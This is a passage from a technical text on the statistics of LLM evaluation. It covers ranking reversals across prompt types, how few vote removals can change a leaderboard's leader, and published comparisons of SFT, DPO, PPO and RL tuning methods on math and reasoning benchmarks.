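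A reversal on an unexpected slice can still be real, and the best way to check is to draw new prompts from that slice. With about 200 new prompts, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Only one slice is being tested, so the usual 5% threshold applies. Because of the winner's curse, the new gap will typically be smaller than the original one. If new prompts are unavailable, the evaluator can search for reversals in one half of the existing prompts and test them on the other half, though each half has less power than the full set.

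### Removing the prompts that favor the leader most

An extreme version of this search, called worst-case removal, selects individual prompts by their results instead of slices. The evaluator finds the smallest number of prompts whose removal would change the top-ranked model.

When two methods are scored right or wrong on the same prompts, the smallest number of removals that changes the leader is easy to calculate. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, A alone was right on 50 and B alone on 30. Removing 21 of the prompts that only A got right, or 4.2% of the test, puts B ahead by 30 to 29. Reversing the results on just 11 of those prompts puts B ahead by 41 to 39, because each reversal takes a win from A and gives it to B.

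If the evaluator instead removed 21 of the 500 prompts at random, A's lead of 20 prompts would usually end up between 17 and 21.

The share of prompts that must be removed to reverse the ranking is almost exactly the size of the lead, so it can be tiny even when the evidence for the lead is good. Throughout the table, the methods differ on 16% of prompts.

| Prompts | A alone right | B alone right | A's lead | z-score | Removals needed |
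|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 30 | 4.0 points | 2.2 | 21 (4.2%) |
| 5,000 | 431 | 369 | 1.2 points | 2.2 | 63 (1.3%) |
| 50,000 | 4,100 | 3,900 | 0.4 points | 2.2 | 201 (0.4%) |

The evidence that A is better is equally strong in every row. The largest test looks the most fragile when fragility is measured as a percentage, because it can detect a smaller lead.

### Removing votes from a leaderboard

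On a leaderboard that uses the Bradley-Terry model, the calculation is harder, because every vote can affect the strength of every model. Trying all possible sets of votes would take far too long. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use a fast approximation:

1. Fit the strengths to all the votes and pick the pair of models closest to changing places.
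2. Estimate how much the removal of each vote, including votes between other models, would change the gap between those two.
3. Remove the votes that support the gap most, up to a limit.
4. Refit the strengths to check whether the order has really changed. If it hasn't, try the next closest pair.

Surprising votes influence the fitted strengths most, because a vote's influence is proportional to the difference between the actual result and the predicted probability. If a contestant with a predicted 95% chance of winning loses, the loss has 19 times as much influence as a win would have had in the opposite direction.

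In a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing just two changed which model ranked first. Two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied for the lead, and in the removed votes, one of them had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows how many changes each team needed to replace the leader. This version of MT-Bench, the older set of chat questions, has expert judges, and WebDev Arena collects votes on web pages that models build.

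| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

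These counts are upper limits. Both teams refitted the strengths to confirm that the leader changed, but neither searched every possible set of votes, so smaller sets may exist. The two counts for WebDev Arena differ by a factor of ten, so a search that finds no small set that changes the leader is only moderate evidence that none exists.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because its questions are carefully designed and its judges are experts. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, which makes a near tie at the top less likely, and they found that rankings are more sensitive when the models' strengths are close. The basketball result also shows that a low count can have causes other than bad prompts or careless voters, since basketball games involve no prompts or voters.

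Random removal again has a much smaller effect. Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the human votes from Chatbot Arena, about 575 votes, in each of 100 random trials. The leader stayed the same in 77 trials, and in all 100 on every other dataset. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes barely affected the overall order on Chatbot Arena. Even 30 carefully chosen reversals only lowered its Kendall correlation with the original order to about 0.985.

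Counting statistical ties makes a ranking more stable. Chatbot Arena can give several models the same rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Under this rule, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 human votes instead of two to change which models shared first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues required a model to overtake its neighbor by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped, which took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking it. The exact multiple is uncertain because their intervals are approximate and don't account for dependence between prompts or bias in the judging.

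Larger changes do happen in practice when a site retires a model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the model with the largest expected effect from the human Chatbot Arena data, along with all its votes, which were 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining 63 models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten places. Retiring a typical model should change the ranking less.

### What to conclude from a fragile lead

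A low removal count means that the lead is small relative to the number of prompts or votes, and that a few wrong records could decide which model ranks first. Three mistaken votes could have decided the order in the Chatbot Arena data, but three mistaken answer keys could not have done so in the 500-prompt example, where changing the leader takes at least 11 reversals.

Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern for public voting sites. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to add only nine votes to change the leader on the smaller dataset in the table. They chose those votes knowing all the others, which made this easier than attacking a live site.

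Fragility does not show that the leader is worse than the runner-up, or that the order depends on the kind of prompt. The evaluator selected the removed prompts by their results, so they are not a slice, and no group of users sends only the prompts on which A happened to fail. The number of removed prompts is also a poor substitute for a confidence interval. In the table of invented tests, removal shares ranged from 0.4% to 4.2% at the same z-score of 2.2. On Chatbot Arena the share looks especially small because most votes involved neither of the two leading models.

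The method's most practical use is finding records worth checking. Huang and colleagues had a language model review the two decisive votes, and it rated both as unlike what a typical user would prefer. Deleting them for that reason would bias the ranking, since voters may have made equally odd choices in favor of the same model. An evaluator who wants to exclude unreliable votes should write a rule that doesn't mention the models' names, apply it to the whole dataset, and refit the ranking.

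## Published cases in which the ranking depends on the prompts

Researchers often find that one method does best on some tests and another does best on others. This shows that the ranking depends on the prompts only if both leads are larger than the noise and nothing else changed between the tests. Four of the studies below compare training methods, but none firmly establishes a reversal in the ranking of two methods. The evidence is stronger for reversals between a tuned model and its starting model, and between finished chat models.

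### School arithmetic and competition mathematics

In the preprint *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with up to eight methods. All the methods used the same software and learning rate and trained on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. SFT learned from correct solutions, the preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers, and SGRPO, a variant of GRPO, used reinforcement learning. Li then tested five of the tuned 1.5-billion-parameter models on GSM8K's test problems and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

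| Method | GSM8K, 1,319 problems | Place | MATH, 5,000 problems | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 1 | 26.58% | 4 |
| SFT | 54.4% | 2 | 27.04% | 1 |
| KTO | 51.2% | 3 | 26.64% | 3 |
| DPO | 49.1% | 4 | 26.50% | 5 |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 5 | 26.72% | 2 |

SGRPO falls from first to fourth and SimPO rises from last to second. Li describes this as an inversion of the ranking, but the spread between the best and worst methods also shrinks, from 19.3 points to 0.54. With 5,000 problems and an accuracy of 27%, the standard error of a single score is

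√(0.27 × 0.73 / 5,000) = 0.63 points

The whole spread on MATH is smaller than that. It amounts to 27 problems, and SimPO's lead over SGRPO amounts to seven.

A paired analysis could in principle detect such small gaps. SFT's 27-problem lead over DPO would be significant at the 5% level if the two models disagreed on no more than 189 of the 5,000 problems. With a Bonferroni correction for the ten possible pairs, the limit falls to 92. Models tuned with different methods probably disagree on more than that. Li also doesn't report how much MATH scores vary between training runs. On GSM8K, SimPO's three runs ranged from 36.9% to 41.1%.

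The order of SGRPO and SimPO on MATH is therefore unresolved. The data do show that SGRPO's lead is much larger on GSM8K than on MATH, but they give little evidence that the order reverses between the two benchmarks (Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of about 0.4).

Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training. Results from three tests of general knowledge and common sense support this. The tuned models' averages differed by at most 0.47 points, and none was more than 0.29 points from the untuned model's average. This evidence is convincing for models tuned only on school arithmetic, but it provides little evidence about methods applied to varied preference data, which covers many kinds of prompts.

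### Reversals from model size and answer extraction

Li's most striking result comes from changing the model's size rather than the prompts. Five methods were tested at both 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and nine of the ten possible pairs change order on GSM8K between the two sizes, all except IPO and KTO.

| Method | 1.5B, strict extraction | 7B, strict extraction | 7B, flexible extraction |
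|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The test problems are the same in every column, so the change cannot come from the prompts. The starting model and part of the training procedure differ. Training all the weights of the 7B model needed too much hardware, so Li used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

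The ranking also depends on how answers are extracted from the model's output. Strict extraction accepts an answer only in the required format, while flexible extraction also finds numbers written in other ways. At 7B, SimPO is first with strict extraction but fourth of five with flexible extraction, and its lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. Flexible extraction lowers SimPO's score, probably because flexible extractors usually take the last number in the text, which may come after the correct answer.

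DPO's rise past SFT is more robust. At 1.5B, DPO trails SFT under both the strict and flexible extraction rules. At 7B, it leads by 7.4 points with strict extraction and 4.7 points with flexible extraction, and the smaller lead is about three times its unpaired standard error. This is good evidence that these DPO and SFT checkpoints rank differently at the two model sizes.

Li's results are weaker evidence about the methods because each method effectively has only one 7B run. Li reports a standard deviation of zero for several of the 7B results, but a software fault had made the runs process the data in the same order, so repeated runs were identical. Li corrected the fault and retrained the 1.5B models, and SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs.

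At 3 billion parameters, the extraction rule even determines whether tuning appears to help.

| 3B model | Strict extraction | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |

SFT raises the model's score by 7 points under one rule and lowers it by 19 under the other. These scores also weaken Li's argument that LoRA did not cause the changes at 7B. Li tuned the 3B model with and without LoRA and found little difference, but compared strict scores, which at 3B depend largely on formatting.

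Li also trained 20 variants of DPO, including the original, five times each on the 1.5B model. None was significantly better than the original after a Bonferroni correction, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. Li estimates that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That seems far too optimistic, because with a typical standard deviation of 2 points between runs and the corrected threshold, an 80% chance would require a difference of about 5 points. ORPO, the best variant, averaged 4.1 points above DPO and may really be better on this test.

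### One year's exam and the next

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition. Language-model researchers usually use a set of 30 problems for each year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Developers often report scores on the 2024 problems.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each, using different random seeds to generate the answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the 15 is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if a model's answers to different problems are independent, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points. The largest standard deviation for AIME 2024 in their main table is 8.9.

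Even a standard deviation of 5 points makes single runs unreliable. If the scores of two equally good models each vary this much, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs per model, and ten runs reduce the gap's standard deviation to 2.2 points. Hardware added further variation, with the same model's score on AIME 2024 differing by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

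They then tested published models on the 2024 and 2025 problems, with ten runs each. The table shows some of the models tuned by reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RL) or by SFT, along with Math-Instruct, the developer's own tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Starting model | Tuned model | Tuning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain over starting model, 2024 | Gain over starting model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
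| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | RL | 30.7% | 7.8% | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | RL | 28.0% | 8.8% | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Instruct | developer's own | 15.7% | 10.7% | −5.0 | +2.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0% | 30.3% | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1 | SFT | 19.0% | 21.0% | +6.7 | +13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker | SFT | 30.5% | 26.0% | +18.2 | +18.7 |
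| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker2 | SFT | 53.0% | 41.0% | +40.7 | +33.7 |

LIMR leads Math-Instruct by 15.0 points in 2024 and trails it by 2.9 in 2025. Answer noise gives each gap a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 2024 lead is very secure for those 30 problems, but the 2025 deficit is not quite significant even for that year's problems.

The choice of problems adds more uncertainty. If the difference between the two models' chances of success has a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, this choice alone gives each year's gap a standard error of about 5.5 points. On that assumption, LIMR's lead in 2024 still stands out from the noise, but its deficit in 2025 is almost no evidence about which model is better at problems of that kind. It remains unclear whether the ranking really reverses, although LIMR's advantage clearly did not carry over to the 2025 exam.

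Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting and conclude that SFT generalizes better. But scores may also have fallen because the 2025 exam was harder, and OpenThinker2, an SFT model, lost 12 points too. Gains over the starting model are more informative. Several RL models lose most of their gain in 2025, while the SFT models in the table keep most of theirs or increase it. DeepScaleR is an exception among the RL models, with almost the same gain in both years.

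This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of using RL rather than SFT. The three SFT models come from a different starting model than LIMR and Oat-Zero. At least s1.1 and OpenThinker were also trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and the RL models' training lacked that information. The token limit was 4,096 for the models based on Qwen2.5-Math and 32,768 for the others, and the longer limit could matter more on a harder exam.

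The 2024 problems could have favored LIMR and Oat-Zero in at least two ways. Their developers may have chosen settings or checkpoints that happened to do well on those problems, or the problems may have leaked into the pretraining data of Qwen2.5-Math. Leakage would also have raised the starting model's score, which does fall from 20.7% to 8.7%. But a harder exam would also lower that score, so we can't tell the explanations apart from these two exams alone.

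### PPO and DPO by skill

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is an older but better-controlled comparison of two RLHF methods. The researchers tuned the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with both methods on each of five preference datasets, and trained PPO's reward model on exactly the preference pairs that DPO used. The Interconnects post on DPO and PPO described results from this comparison. The researchers grouped 11 benchmarks into six skills and reported a score for each. The table shows PPO's lead over DPO in points.

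| Preference data | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Average of six skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Average | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.7 |

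Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average lead over DPO is significant at the 5% level, but they do not report tests for the separate skills. The same kind of test, a paired t-test over the five datasets, gives a p-value of about 0.05 for PPO's lead in coding and 0.2 for DPO's lead in truthfulness. It is plausible that the ranking reverses between coding and truthfulness, but five datasets are too few to establish this.

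Whether DPO or PPO produces more truthful models also depends on the training data. DPO models were more truthful with four of the datasets, but PPO models were more truthful with UltraFeedback, which produced the best models overall.

PPO's average advantage in safety comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. Tuning on those data lowered the SFT model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. PPO made little difference to safety with the other data.

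If the average gaps are taken at face value, the overall ranking depends on the weight of truthfulness. PPO's average lead on the other five skills is 1.3 points, so the methods tie when truthfulness has a weight of

1.3 / (1.3 + 2.5) = 34%

Equal weights give truthfulness 17% of the total. Someone who gives it twice the weight of all the other skills combined would rank DPO first, though the gap may be noise.

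Averaging over a broad skill category can also hide differences between tests. PPO's average lead on instruction following is only 0.1 points. That category combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, which uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers obey instructions. Ivison and colleagues report that PPO leads by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tends to do better on the older version. If the three tests have equal weight, PPO must trail by at least about 3 points on IFEval. Because the tests differ in scoring as well as prompts, the contrast could partly reflect the judge's preferences.

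The choice of prompts can also change how checkpoints from the same training run rank. In one study, further PPO training improved results on AlpacaEval but lowered them on IFEval and GSM8K. An early checkpoint can therefore rank above a later one on math word problems but below it on open-ended requests.

### Tasks that the model can already do

Several research groups have reported that reinforcement learning on checkable answers works almost as well with shortcuts such as rewarding answers at random, training on a single problem, or learning only from wrong answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these claims on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mirage or Method?*. They suspected that the shortcuts work only on tasks the model can already solve fairly often when given many attempts, as measured by pass@k.

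The table shows Qwen's accuracy after training with different rewards. Majority voting rewards agreement with the model's most common answer, and entropy minimization trains the model to be more certain of its answers. Operation is a reasoning task from the KOR-Bench benchmark, BBH is a mixed set of reasoning tasks, and SynLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| Reward | MATH500 | Operation | BBH | SynLogic |
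|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8% | 27.2% | 45.2% | 1.5% |
| Correct answers | 71.0% | 82.4% | 62.7% | 42.6% |
| Random | 57.5% | 53.6% | 32.7% | 10.2% |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0% | 60.8% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Majority voting | 69.4% | 56.4% | 33.6% | 2.8% |
| Entropy minimization | 70.8% | 67.2% | 37.5% | 1.5% |

Training that rewards correct answers ranks first on every test, but its lead over entropy minimization varies widely. On MATH500 the lead is only 0.2 points, so someone who used only that test could conclude that entropy minimization is practically as good. On SynLogic the lead is 41.1 points, and entropy minimization gains nothing over the untrained model.

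The researchers trained separate models for MATH500 and SynLogic, on mathematics and logic puzzles respectively, so the two columns differ in both test and training data. Operation, BBH and SynLogic are easier to compare because they all test models trained on the same logic puzzles.

The ranking of tuned and untuned models clearly reverses within these columns. Training with random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26.4 points and lowered its score on BBH by 12.5. For both Qwen and Llama, training with each of the five alternatives to correct rewards (the four in the table and a reward for correct formatting) produced a model that beat its starting model on Operation and fell behind it on BBH. Some of the gaps are small, but noise is very unlikely to produce the same pattern in all ten cases.

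The tuned models' gains could still come from formatting as well as reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B was not tuned to follow instructions, and a reward for formatting alone raised its score on Operation by 10 points. The tuned models may have learned to present answers in a form the scoring program could read. This matters to a developer deciding whether to use one of them, because better answer extraction might give the untuned model the same gain.

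The ranking of two shortcuts, entropy minimization and random rewards, may also reverse. Entropy minimization scores 13.6 points higher than random rewards on Operation but 8.7 points lower on SynLogic. The table allows many such comparisons, and each method was trained only once, so a new test is needed to confirm this reversal.

Leaked test problems may also explain why the shortcuts work so well on mathematics. Qwen, when given the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, completed the rest word for word in 40.2% of cases, but it never did so on Operation. Since the shortcuts also raised scores on Operation, they can work without leakage, although leakage may have increased Qwen's gains in mathematics.

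The proposed link with pass@k does not fit every result. Wu and colleagues class mathematics as a poor match for Llama, yet training only on wrong answers raised Llama's MATH500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for normal training. On SynLogic, Llama scored 0.0% after training only on wrong answers and 21.0% after normal training. How well the model already does on a task is a useful warning for anyone generalizing from one test, but it does not predict exactly where this kind of shortcut will fail.

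### Finished chat models by type of prompt

For finished chat models, there are enough votes to estimate how the ranking varies between types of prompts. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, used a set of about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes and compared ten well-known models. Each prompt can have any of ten tags, such as code, mathematics or specificity. In place of the Bradley-Terry model's single strength per model, they used

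strength of model i on a prompt = β₀ᵢ + Σ xₖβₖᵢ

Here xₖ is 1 if the prompt has tag k and 0 if not, β₀ᵢ is the model's strength on a prompt without tags, and βₖᵢ is how much tag k raises or lowers that strength.

The table shows the estimated rank of four models on prompts with a single tag, with the 95% rank interval from pairwise comparisons in parentheses.

| Model | Code | Problem solving | Specificity | Mathematics |
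|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the intervals are wide. On problem solving, eight of the ten models could be first, so Qwen-Max's move from first in mathematics to second in problem solving isn't evidence that the choice of prompts changed its rank.

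Grok-4's rank changes much more. Its interval of 1 to 1 on specificity means that it is significantly better than all nine other models. Its interval of 6 to 10 on problem solving means that at least five of those models are significantly better than it, so its order with each of them reverses. Qwen-Max is significantly better than at least six of the nine other models on code and significantly worse than at least five on specificity, so at least two models are in both groups.

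These are the best-supported reversals among finished models in the studies discussed here, but they have two weaknesses. First, the table's four columns come from a larger table with ten tags, which offers 450 combinations of a model and two tags, and the intervals do not correct for searching through them. Second, the rankings depend on the regression, because real prompts often have several tags. One of the paper's examples, a request for brand names, has the tags for domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy. If few prompts have only the specificity tag, the estimate for such prompts relies on the assumption that the effects of tags add up.

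A ranking for the specificity tag alone therefore differs from a ranking on all prompts that have this tag. A company could check whether the result holds for its own use by comparing Grok-4 with its rivals on prompts that have the same combinations of tags as its users' prompts.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also give an example of a reversal that their data do not support. They fitted the strength of each of five older models as a straight-line function of prompt length. Some of the lines cross, so the estimated ranking changes as prompts get longer. But the crossings could all be noise, because no two slopes differ significantly and, for very long prompts, every model's rank interval runs from first to last.

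### One overall ranking or separate rankings

Someone choosing a single model for unpredictable requests needs an overall ranking. It uses all the prompts, so it can detect smaller differences than a ranking on one slice of them, and it gives developers less opportunity to advertise whichever slice favors them. It also works well for consistently strong or weak models. ChatGPT-4o has an estimated rank between first and fourth on all ten tags, while Amazon Nova is never above seventh. Spangher and colleagues also found consistency among training methods, with GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline on their two tasks.

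The main argument for separate rankings is that the overall mix of prompts may differ from what the reader would use. A hospital that wants help with letters to patients would give almost no weight to programming, which made up about 30% of the LMArena prompts that Jung and colleagues examined.

Separate rankings are also more useful when an organization can use several models. In the earlier example with 300 chat and 100 reasoning prompts, sending the chat prompts to A and the reasoning prompts to B would raise the average from 70 with A alone to 73.75.

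*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) extends this idea to single prompts. Its method trains a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry strength for every chat model. A router that used these predictions to choose a model for each prompt reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. A router that ignored the prompt could do no better than the best single model available to it, so unless the result was luck, the differences between prompts were predictable enough to be useful, at least for winning users' votes.

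The danger of separate rankings is that they encourage people to switch models because of noise. One remedy is to combine each slice's result with the overall one. Suppose A leads B by 2 points overall but trails by 8 on medical prompts, with a standard error of 5 points on that slice. If true leads typically vary between slices with a standard deviation of 3 points, the medical result should get a weight of

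3² / (3² + 5²) = 26%

and the overall lead should get the rest. The combined estimate is a lead for B of about 0.6 points on medical prompts, which is hardly a reason to switch. With ten times as many medical prompts and the same observed gap, the weight rises to 78% and B's estimated lead to 5.8 points. The calculation assumes that medical prompts are not known in advance to be unusual. If B was tuned on medical data, its result on that slice deserves more weight from the start.
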